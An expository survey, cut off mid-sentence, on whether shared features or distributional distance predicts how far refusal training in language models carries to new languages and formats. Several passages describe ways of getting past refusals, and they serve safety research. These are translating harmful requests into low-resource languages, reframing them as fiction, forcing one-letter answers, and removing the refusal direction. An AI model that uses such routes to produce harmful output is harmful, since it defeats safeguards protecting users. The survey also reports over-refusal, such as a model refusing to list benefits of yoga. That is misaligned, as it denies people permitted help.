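# Does shared feature structure or distributional distance predict how far safety fine-tuning generalises?

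## Safety fine-tuning and the question of where it holds

Safety fine-tuning is further training that a developer gives a pretrained language model so that it refuses or otherwise avoids harmful output. The developer trains on a limited set of examples, often a few thousand, but users write in languages, styles and formats that the examples left out. Researchers have measured many times how far the refusals carry over to such prompts, but predicting this is harder. To make a prediction, a developer needs a quantity they can compute before release. Researchers in transfer learning, the study of how training on one task helps or harms performance on another, disagree about which quantity to use.

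### How a model comes to refuse, and how evaluators score it

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on written examples of good responses, so that it answers instructions it might otherwise have merely continued. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well on those predictions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and directly raises the probability of the "chosen" answer relative to the "rejected" one. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a DPO dataset in which the chosen answer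 to every harmful question is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. Its English training portion has only 2,889 such pairs.

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, and the first few words usually determine whether it refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give an example from Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct. A user asks for a defamatory article claiming that a U.S. president is addicted to heroin, and the model replies that it cannot create content that defames a president "or any individual". To score replies in bulk, Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and had a second model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each reply was harmful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, also measured refusal at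 the first token, comparing the probability that it opens a refusal with the probability that it opens anything else.

Studies often report a compliance rate and an attack success rate. The compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. The two can differ considerably because a model may not refuse a prompt but still produce nothing useful to an attacker. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with about a quarter of harmful prompts in Belarusian, while the attack success rate was 16%.

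Both figures depend heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested one attack, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages (which have little text in the training data), on three target models. Keyword matching put the attack's success rate between 0.92 and 1.00, while an evaluator built on the Qwen3 model put it between 0.00 and 0.06. Keyword matching looks for English apologies, so it misses refusals in other languages and counts garbled text as a success, which may explain much of the gap. The opposite error also occurs. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of models that call tools and read web pages, audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% avoided the request because of its language or failed to produce a usable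 answer.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a better judge. GPT-5.2 graded replies from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe refusal), with 4 and above counted as safe, and human graders agreed with the resulting labels more than 93% of the time. A model that refused everything would get full marks from even a perfect judge of harm, so careful evaluators also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 0.4% of translated attacks but refused 31.8% of harmless prompts built from the same templates.

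### Features as directions, and the refusal direction

When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of *d* numbers for each token, called its activation. This list is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as the text's language or sentiment. According to a widely held hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

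Suppose a toy model's activations have two dimensions and average (5, 4) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit arrow (0.8, 0.6). The projection of a new activation onto this arrow is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For an activation at (5, 0), that is 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the activation's length, here 4/5 = 0.8. It therefore depends only on the angle, with 1 meaning the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. An activation at (−3, 4) also has length 5, but its projection is 0 because it is at a right angle to the arrow.

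A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two that are not parallel give a plane. A plane fills the whole space of the toy model but only a tiny part of the space of a real model, which has thousands of dimensions. Similarly, a model's feature space is the set of all functions that weighted sums of its activations can express. Feature overlap is how much of what a new task needs lies in the feature directions that the original training used.

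Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction, which is the toy calculation carried out on a real model:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here *H* is a set of harmful prompts, *N* is a set of harmless ones, and *h(x)* is the activation on prompt *x* at one layer and one token position. The researchers used 128 prompts of each kind, computed a candidate direction at every layer and at several positions, and kept the one that worked best in two tests. One test subtracts from every activation its projection onto the direction. In the toy model, this turns (5, 0) into (1.8, −2.4), which has no component along (0.8, 0.6). After this subtraction, 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters answered harmful requests they had previously refused. The other test adds the direction to the activations on harmless prompts. Gemma 7B then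 refused a request to list the physical benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

These interventions are stronger evidence for the refusal direction than a correlation between activations and behaviour would be. Still, treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals where the model lacks some ability. However, steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

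Two such directions can differ in length as well as angle, and cosine similarity measures only the angle. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the retained component, the share of the English refusal direction that reappears in another language's harmful-minus-harmless difference. If that difference in the toy model were (2, 1.5), its cosine similarity with the English (4, 3) would be 1, but its retained component would be only 50%. The model would separate harmful from harmless along the same direction as in English, but half as strongly.

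### Distances between distributions

The other approach is based on the data. It compares the prompts used in safety training (the source distribution) with the new kind of prompt on which the model is then judged (the target distribution). A divergence, in the broad sense, is any measure of how far apart two distributions are, and three such measures are common.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over draws from *P*, of the log of how much more likely *P* makes each outcome than *Q* does:

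$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose half of a model's users write in Spanish and half in English, while the safety prompts were 10% Spanish and 90% English. Based on language alone, the divergence of the users' prompts from the safety prompts is about 0.51, and in the reverse order it is about 0.37, so the order matters. If the safety prompts had contained no Spanish, the first figure would be infinite.

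The Wasserstein-1 distance treats the two distributions as piles of sand and asks for the smallest average distance over which one must carry the grains to turn one pile into the other. An equivalent formula takes the largest gap in average value over all test functions *f* that change no faster than their input does (the condition that *f* has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1):

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_{L} \le 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_P f(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q f(x)\,\big|$$

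Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) represents every input by a vector φ(*x*), averages the vectors within each distribution, and measures the length of the difference:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_P\,\varphi(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q\,\varphi(x)\,\big\|$$

If φ(*x*) is the model's own activation *h(x)*, then the MMD between harmful and harmless prompts is exactly the length of the refusal direction. Distance and features are therefore less opposed than they appear in the two literatures. A distance computed on activations reflects some of what the model has learned, unlike one computed on raw text, but it adds up differences in every direction, whether or not they are relevant to refusal.

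### One request under three changes

A model trained to refuse the earlier request for an article about the president in plain English may still comply if a user translates the request. Ivanova translated this request and several hundred others into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik.

The user can also keep the request in English but reword it as fiction, for example as a scene in which a tabloid editor dictates tomorrow's front page to a junior reporter. Most of the request's wording is now typical of fiction, but the resulting article is no less defamatory.

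A third user changes the task to a multiple-choice question, listing four headlines about the president's supposed addiction and asking for only the letter of the one that would do the most damage. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines this kind of change on questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and tracks the cosine similarity between each question's activation and the refusal direction. A one-letter answer leaves no room for the opening words in which a refusal normally appears.

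The proper response to the request is the same in all of these versions. The effects of the changes also don't simply add up. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) translated WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts with long role-play framings, and found that refusal was higher in Bengali than in English, by 27.8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because the models follow an elaborate framing less competently in Bengali. A predictor that assumes every departure from the training prompts makes failure more likely would wrongly predict less refusal in Bengali.

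### Three candidate predictors

To predict which versions the model would still refuse, a developer would naturally look first at the distance between the source and target distributions. Intuitively, training holds near its examples and weakens further away, and on raw text a developer can estimate the distance without examining the model's internals. Several earlier studies reported that such distances track error on a new task.

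The alternative to distributional distance is feature overlap. If a rewritten request still moves the model's activations along the direction that safety training tied to refusal, the model should still refuse, however unfamiliar the text looks. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) supports this view by proving, in a simplified model of learning, that two tasks can share all their features and still be arbitrarily far apart in KL divergence or Wasserstein-1 distance.

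Evidence from multilingual models points to a third possible predictor, the amount of pretraining data. Developers seldom publish what they pretrain on, so researchers use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web text, as a stand-in. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* reported in 2023 that the rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 55% as languages became scarcer. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) regressed attack success on the logarithm of that share across the 24 official languages of the European Union and found that attacks tended to succeed more often in scarcer languages. But in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English, the language with the most data.

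The model refused most requests in Belarusian and hardly any in Tajik. If the safety prompts were all in English, KL divergence cannot explain this difference, because the divergence of either language's prompts from the safety prompts is infinite. Feature overlap can, since Ivanova found that, at the layer she used, the Belarusian refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one and the Tajik direction was nearly at right angles to it. But Belarusian is also better resourced than Tajik, which could also explain the difference. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) has a similar confound. How well a model's representations of a language matched its representations of English correlated at 0.73 with how much English-only training reduced toxic output in that language, but the languages that benefited least were also those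 with the fewest pretraining tokens.

Pretraining data might affect how far safety fine-tuning generalises by creating feature overlap between languages, or the overlap might be only a by-product of that data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) complicate the first explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, although a direction learned from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource ones. Languages that are scarce in pretraining data are usually scarce in safety data too, and *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that separating the two effects would require controlled comparisons, with training records broken down by language.

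## What divergence measures guarantee, and what they leave out

A theorem supports the intuition that training has less effect on inputs further from the training data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a limit on how often a classifier can err on a new distribution, given its error rate on the old one and the distance between the two. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, so it applies to refusal if we treat the model as a classifier that sorts prompts into "refuse" and "answer". An error is then either answering a prompt the model should refuse or refusing one it should answer.

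Let *h* be the classifier, and let *H* be the class of rules that training could have produced. The source error ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) is the share of source prompts that *h* gets wrong, and the target error ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) is the same share on the target. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled prompts grows, the bound is:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) \;+\; \lambda$$

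### The terms of the bound

A developer can measure the source error directly, on safety prompts held back from training.

The divergence term is built from disagreements. Take any two rules in *H* and collect the inputs on which they disagree. Some share of the source falls in that set, and some share of the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares, over all pairs of rules:

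$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big|\Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\big|$$

Half of this divergence lies between 0 and 1, and estimating it doesn't require the correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues first state a version of the bound that compares the distributions on every possible set of inputs. They then drop that version because no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of its distance for arbitrary distributions, and because the distance includes differences that are irrelevant to every rule in *H*. To estimate the divergence in practice, they label source examples 0 and target examples 1 and train a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence, though this shortcut tends to underestimate it.

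The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single rule:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

It appears in the bound because the proof compares *h* with that best rule, *h\**. On the target, *h* can err only where *h\** errs or where the two disagree. They disagree on at most a fraction ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ε<sub>S</sub>(*h\**) of source inputs, and that fraction can be higher on the target by at most half the divergence. Adding the error of *h\** on the target gives the bound.

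Estimating λ requires the correct answers on the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier. Zhan and Zeng (2023), in *To transfer or not transfer*, give this as one reason why researchers seldom use such bounds to estimate transfer. The usual solution is to assume that λ is small. For product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that one good sentiment classifier exists for all products, since praise is positive whatever the product. The matching assumption for refusal is that one rule, "refuse if harmful", suits every language and style. That seems safe for translations, where the correct response is the same as for the original. But a developer who has the translated prompts and the correct responses can test the model on them directly.

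### Why an upper bound is a poor forecast

Suppose every prompt is either harmful or harmless, and is written in either English or Spanish. Half the prompts in each language are harmful. *H* contains every rule that compares a weighted sum of these two traits with a cut-off. The safety prompts are all in English, and the new users all write in Spanish.

One rule in *H* refuses harmful prompts in both languages, and another refuses them only in English. Neither makes errors on the English source, and λ is 0 because the first rule is right everywhere. *H* also contains a rule that refuses everything in Spanish and nothing in English, and one that never refuses anything. These two disagree on all of the Spanish target and none of the source, so half the divergence is 1. For the first two rules, the bound on target error is therefore 1, which is already the maximum possible error. Their actual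 target errors are 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which answers every harmful request in Spanish. English training data can't distinguish these two rules, and the bound can't either because it holds for every rule in *H* at once.

The bound can be nearly as uninformative on real data. Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon reviews of five kinds of product to test sentiment classifiers on clothing reviews. When the source (training) reviews were of books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was "well above 1/2", so the bound was higher than the error rate of random guessing. They did not present the bound as a substitute for the true error. More distant sources did produce more errors on clothing, so the distance was useful for ranking the sources even though its size meant little.

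The opposite failure, called concept drift, arises when the inputs match but the correct answers conflict. Suppose a company moves its public chatbot, unchanged, to a team of vetted security researchers. The prompts stay the same, but the model should now answer the 30% that concern malware instead of refusing them. Every divergence between the two sets of prompts is 0, yet a rule that was perfect for the public now errs on 30% of prompts. The bound equals this error rate exactly, but its whole value comes from λ, which is 0.3 here and can't be calculated without target labels.

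Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, worked out a case of this kind for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Their source and target tasks had different true weights but the same distribution over 100 input variables, so the distance between the input distributions was zero throughout. Fitting the 300 target examples alone gives an excess error (the error beyond unavoidable noise) of 0.125. The alternative is to fit one set of weights to the source and target examples together. By their formulas, this pooling always helps if the two true weight vectors are less than about 0.35 apart, and never helps if they are more than about 0.61 apart. In between, a few source examples help and too many do harm.

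Yang and colleagues derived the exact error in the limit of many variables and examples, whereas earlier work had mostly derived bounds. Exact errors matter for prediction because bounds may be loose, so a method with a lower upper bound than another may still perform worse.

### What a distance compares

In the Spanish example, suppose that no rule in *H* can depend on language. Any two rules then disagree on all harmful prompts, all harmless ones, both or neither, and each of those sets makes up the same share of the English prompts as of the Spanish ones. The divergence drops from 2 to 0, and the bound guarantees that a rule with no errors in English has none in Spanish. The KL divergence of the Spanish prompts from the English ones is still infinite, because the prompts have not changed. Ben-David's divergence therefore already depends on what the model can distinguish.

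Debates about "distance versus features" tend to conflate two separate choices: whether to measure raw inputs or learned activations, and whether to compare whole distributions or only the directions and subspaces they occupy. In a toy two-dimensional activation space, clusters around (1, 0) and (100, 0) are about 99 apart in Wasserstein-1 distance, yet they lie along the same line. The point sets {(0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0)} and {(0, 0.1), (0, −0.1)} are only about 0.14 apart, but they lie on perpendicular lines and so share no direction.

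Researchers have tried all four combinations. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) surveys measures for text, many of which compare word frequencies. A common one is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that stays finite even if two vocabularies share no words. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2023) computes a Wasserstein distance between the outputs of a pretrained encoder, the part of a model that turns inputs into activations. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) compares raw inputs one direction at a time. Tahir and colleagues compare what a new task needs with the feature space learned in pretraining.

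| | Whole distributions | Directions or subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw inputs** | Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies (Kashyap and colleagues) | Ratio of target to source variance along each main direction of the inputs (Mallinar and colleagues) |
| **Learned activations** | Wasserstein distance between encoder outputs (Mehra and colleagues) | Feature-space overlap (Tahir and colleagues) |

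Tahir and colleagues prove that KL divergence and Wasserstein-1 distance between data distributions need not track transfer. This result applies to the top left cell, but not to distances between activations. Their own measure depends on the function that the target task requires, so computing it requires knowing the correct answers, as computing λ does. The diagonal comparison does not show this drawback.

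### Where distances have tracked transfer

The best-known favourable results come from Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*. Their distance applies the sand-moving idea behind Wasserstein distance to labelled examples. The difficulty is to say how far apart two labels are, particularly if one dataset sorts pictures into digits and the other into items of clothing. Their solution is to represent each label *y* by α<sub>y</sub>, the distribution of the inputs that carry it. The cost of moving one labelled example to another combines the distance between the inputs with the Wasserstein distance between the labels:

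$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \Big(d(x,x')^p + W_p^p(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here *p* is at least 1, and the distance between two datasets is the smallest total cost of turning one into the other.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested the distance on five sets of small images: two of handwritten digits and one each of letters, Japanese characters and clothing. They trained a small network on one set, froze its early layers, retrained the rest on another set, and recorded how much the first round of training had reduced the error. Across the pairs, the rank correlation between distance and benefit was −0.59. It was stronger when they kept the target fixed and varied only the processing of the source images, at −0.85 for digits and −0.74 for a larger test with colour photographs. The set closest to MNIST, a standard set of digits, was the letters rather than the other set of digits, and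 training on the letters first did help most.

For text, they first converted each sentence into a vector with BERT, a pretrained language model, and again found a correlation of −0.59. Under the table's categories, the resulting measure is a distance between learned activations, although the method is usually called model-agnostic.

Newer figures are more moderate. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster version that projects the labelled data onto many random lines, where optimal transport takes little computation. The paper correlates distance with the accuracy lost by transferring instead of training on the full target data, so a positive correlation is favourable. On digit, letter and clothing images the rank correlation was 0.40, about the same as for the original distance. On text both versions reached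 an ordinary correlation of 0.48, so distance accounted for a little under a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy. The correlation was stronger in the photograph test, where negative is the favourable sign, at −0.74 for the new version and −0.70 for the old.

These correlations are evidence that distance carries information about transfer, but they concern a different kind of transfer from the one that matters for refusal. In each experiment, the network was trained further on target examples (100 per class in the text experiments). Safety training usually has to work on new kinds of prompt without any examples, which is called zero-shot transfer. This difference affects which distance is suitable. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source but swaps the two labels, so that harmless prompts are labelled "refuse" and harmful ones "answer". The distance of Alvarez-Melis and Fusi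 is then 0, because it identifies each label only by the inputs that carry it. That is reasonable for a network about to retrain its last layers, since swapping two outputs is easy to learn, but without retraining the model would get every prompt wrong.

Mehra and colleagues addressed part of this problem by adding terms for the labels. They start from a reference task, reweight its classes, map its labels onto those of the target, and apply a linear transformation to its activations. Their bound on the target loss is the sum of the reweighted reference loss, a penalty for mismatched labels, and the remaining Wasserstein distance between the transformed and target activations. On several vision and language tasks, the bound was close to the actual loss, so a distance-based bound can be tighter than the one in the Spanish example. But their method also trains a separate classifier for each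 target task.

The evidence is mixed for text models used without retraining. Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 divergences over 130 pairings of source and target, on sentiment analysis and two kinds of word labelling. Simple divergences between word frequencies reliably predicted the drop in performance, and measures such as MMD on a language model's activations predicted it better. The study left out transfer between languages, on the view that it needs different measures, which limits how far the result applies to the best-studied failures of refusal.

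*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) covers seven language tasks and is much less encouraging. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between Jensen-Shannon divergence and the fall in performance from source to target was 0.43 on sentiment analysis, 0.53 on one other task, and between −0.02 and 0.09 on the remaining five. On those five, the fall correlated at 0.86 to 0.98 with the difference in how well models did on each domain after training on it, so performance fell mainly because some domains were harder for any model. For few-shot models, which receive only a handful of examples, the correlation with divergence never exceeded 0.20. Chat models are more like these than like a classifier fine-tuned on one kind of review. Sentiment analysis, where divergence was more predictive than on most tasks, is also the task that Ben-David and colleagues used and one of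 the three in the comparison by Kashyap and colleagues, so the favourable results for text may partly reflect the choice of task.

### The direction of a shift

A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the rule for the correct answer. Even so, the size of the shift does not determine whether performance falls. For example, if an input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, normal target distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5 are both about 0.40 away in Wasserstein-1 distance. In linear regression, an error in that input's weight causes larger prediction errors on average under the wider target than under the original distribution, and smaller ones under the narrower target.

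Mallinar and colleagues worked this out for models with more input variables than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the model they study uses the smallest. They divide the inputs into *k* main directions, which carry most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones. With *n* training examples, and with *R* as the effective number of minor directions, the part of the error that comes from noise in the training labels is roughly:

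$$V_{\text{source}} \approx \frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}, \qquad V_{\text{target}} \approx \alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R}$$

Here the shift multiplies the variance of the main directions by α and that of the minor ones by β. If *k*/*n* is 0.1 and *n*/*R* is 0.02, a shift with α = 2 and β = 0.1 raises the error from 0.12 to about 0.20. If *n*/*R* is 0.4 instead, the same shift lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.24.

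The same pattern appeared in linear models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Blurring the test images, which removes variation, improved accuracy, while random noise, which adds variation to the minor directions, reduced it. Applying both still helped a model trained on 500 images, but the noise harmed one trained on 2,000. But ordinary deep networks lost accuracy under both corruptions, though less from blur than from noise.

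Zhan and Zeng point out that symmetric distances cannot account for cases where transfer from one task to another succeeds but the reverse fails. KL divergence does depend on the order, but for reasons unrelated to what a model learned. Yang and colleagues show that the number of examples also matters. In an example where both tasks have the same true weights, they compared sources whose inputs vary differently from the target's with a source whose inputs match. Every mismatched source gave a lower error than the matched one when the source had fewer examples than the target, and a higher error when it had more. A distance between the two input distributions is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the number of examples.

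## When shared features beat distance: the solvable model

Tahir and colleagues based their case for feature overlap on a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its source and target tasks differ only by concept drift, with no change in the inputs. The resulting formulas support their case under some conditions, but under others the KL divergence predicts the benefit of transfer perfectly.

### The two tasks and the measure of success

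Each input *x* consists of *d* independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The source label is a weighted sum of these numbers, β<sub>s</sub>·*x*, plus noise with standard deviation σ. The target label is β<sub>t</sub>·*x* plus noise of the same size. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the angle θ between them determines how the tasks are related. At 0° the tasks are identical, at 90° the two weighted sums are uncorrelated, and at 180° the target weights are the source weights with their signs reversed.

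The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies the input by *L* matrices in turn:

$$f(x) = x^{T} W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L$$

The last matrix is a single column, so the output is one number. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single weight vector, so the network can express only what linear regression can. The layers still affect which solution training reaches and what a second round of training can reuse. The learned features are the activations just before the last layer.

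Pretraining uses unlimited source data, but the second stage has only *n* target examples. Most of the results depend on the ratio γ = *n*/*d*, the number of target examples per input dimension, and hold when *n* and *d* are both large. Tahir and colleagues considered two ways of reusing the pretrained network. One freezes the features and retrains only the last layer, and the other, full fine-tuning, continues to train every layer. They compared each with a network of the same shape that trains from scratch on the same target examples. The error *R* is the average squared gap between a network's output and the noise-free correct answer, and the transferability is the error that pretraining saves:

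$$\mathcal{T} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{transfer}}\big]$$

If this value is below zero, pretraining made the result worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Comparing against a model trained from scratch separates the effect of pretraining from the difficulty of the target task, but zero-shot transfer has no direct equivalent of this comparison.

### How pretraining reduces the network to one feature

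All the weights start close to zero. Tahir and colleagues analysed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. Under gradient flow, the following quantity stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers:

$$W_l^{T} W_l - W_{l+1} W_{l+1}^{T}$$

The difference between the two products starts near zero because the weights do, so the products remain almost equal throughout training. Since *W<sub>L</sub>* is a single column, *W<sub>L</sub>W<sub>L</sub>*<sup>T</sup> has rank one, so it responds to inputs along only one direction. The layer before it must then have almost rank one too, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer. By the end of pretraining, the product of all the layers equals β<sub>s</sub>, so the one direction left in the features must be β<sub>s</sub>.

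Every hidden unit now computes some multiple of β<sub>s</sub>·*x*, so a layer of 500 units contains 500 scaled copies of one number. For example, suppose there are two inputs, with source weights (1, 0) and target weights (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. The source task doesn't depend on the second input, so the features no longer contain it, and retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

### The error of each method

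With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the target data perfectly. A network that starts near zero finds the shortest of them. It learns the part of β<sub>t</sub> that lies in the directions its examples cover and leaves everything else at zero. On average, *n* random directions out of *d* contain a share γ of the squared length of β<sub>t</sub>, so the network misses a share 1 − γ. Fitting the noise in the labels adds a second term:

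$$R_{\text{scratch}} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma) + \dfrac{\gamma\sigma^2}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

With σ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the error is 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54. The error grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a network with barely enough weights to fit every label needs very large weights to fit the noise. The error therefore falls, rises and falls again as the number of examples grows, a pattern called double descent.

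With frozen features, the network can only choose a multiple of β<sub>s</sub>. The best multiple is cos θ, which leaves the part of β<sub>t</sub> at right angles to β<sub>s</sub> unexplained:

$$R_{\text{frozen}} = \sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n-2}$$

The second term comes from estimating the multiple from noisy examples. In 500 dimensions with 250 examples, this term is never more than about 0.004, so the error is almost exactly sin²θ. Frozen features do not show double descent because only one number has to be estimated.

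Full fine-tuning can change the weights only in the directions that the target examples cover. There it reaches the same solution as training from scratch. In the remaining directions it keeps β<sub>s</sub>, where the scratch-trained network has zero. Its squared error per uncovered direction is therefore proportional to the squared distance between β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>t</sub>, which is 2 − 2cos θ, instead of to the squared length of β<sub>t</sub>, which is 1. The transferability is the difference, multiplied by the uncovered share:

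$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{fine-tuning}} = (1-\gamma)\,(2\cos\theta - 1) \qquad \text{for } \gamma \le 1$$

Fine-tuning breaks even at 60°, where the two weight vectors and the gap between them form an equilateral triangle. Once there are more examples than dimensions, the examples cover every direction and pretraining has no effect. The derivation assumes the inherited part keeps its original length. Later layers can stretch it when the labels are noisy, but in a two-layer network with σ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5 the stretch is only about 1%.

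The table gives the results for those values at three angles. It also gives the KL divergence between the two tasks, which equals (1 − cos θ)/σ² in this model, as derived below.

| Angle between the tasks | KL divergence | Transferability, frozen features | Transferability, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 3.3 | +0.29 | +0.37 |
| 60° | 12.5 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 180° | 50 | +0.54 | −1.5 |

Freezing the features works best at 180°, where the tasks are furthest apart. Retraining the last layer then only has to reverse the sign of one number, and the error drops almost to zero. On the same pair of tasks, fine-tuning every layer gives the worst result in the table. It corrects the sign in the half of the directions that the examples cover and keeps the wrong sign in the other half. Its error is 2.04, about twice that of a model that always answers zero.

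### When pretraining does harm

Even with frozen features, whether transfer succeeds depends on more than the overlap. At θ = 60° and σ = 0.2, frozen features beat training from scratch when γ is below about 0.26, lose between 0.26 and 0.95, and win again in a narrow band around γ = 1. At θ = 30°, they lose only when γ exceeds 1.16. More target data improves the network trained from scratch, but the frozen network's error stays near sin²θ.

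Without noise, and with fewer examples than dimensions, frozen features do harm if γ is greater than cos²θ, meaning that the examples cover a larger share of the target than the source feature does. Noise makes negative transfer less likely, because it degrades the scratch-trained network far more than the frozen-feature network, which has only one number to fit. If σ is above 1, frozen features never do harm while γ is below 1.

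The band around γ = 1 exists even at 90°, where the pretrained feature is useless for the target. Tahir and colleagues call this "anomalous positive transfer". It occurs only because the scratch-trained network does so badly there. When they gave that network the best of several levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the band disappeared. Regularizing the transferred network instead does not help. A penalty of strength λ on its last layer raises the error to

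$$1 - \frac{1+2\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}\cos^2\theta$$

for large *n*. At 30°, a penalty of λ = 1 raises it from 0.25 to about 0.44, since the penalty shrinks the only useful feature the network has.

The amount of source data also matters. If the source labels are noisy and few, fine-tuning carries over pretraining errors along with β<sub>s</sub>. By the formula in the paper's appendix, with σ = 0.2 and only 10% more source examples than dimensions, fine-tuning helps only if the tasks lie within about 46° of each other, compared with 60° for unlimited source data. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in ordinary regression. The final predictor depends on the pretrained models in directions the target data doesn't cover, so poor pretrained models can make it worse. The damage is greatest when the number of source examples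 is close to the number of parameters.

Much of the harm from frozen features arises because pretraining removes every other direction. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, solved a related model in which pretraining amplifies the source direction by a finite amount and keeps the rest. They describe the model of Tahir and colleagues as a special case with infinite source data and features of low rank. With unlimited source data, noise-free labels and γ below 1, the error after freezing the features is

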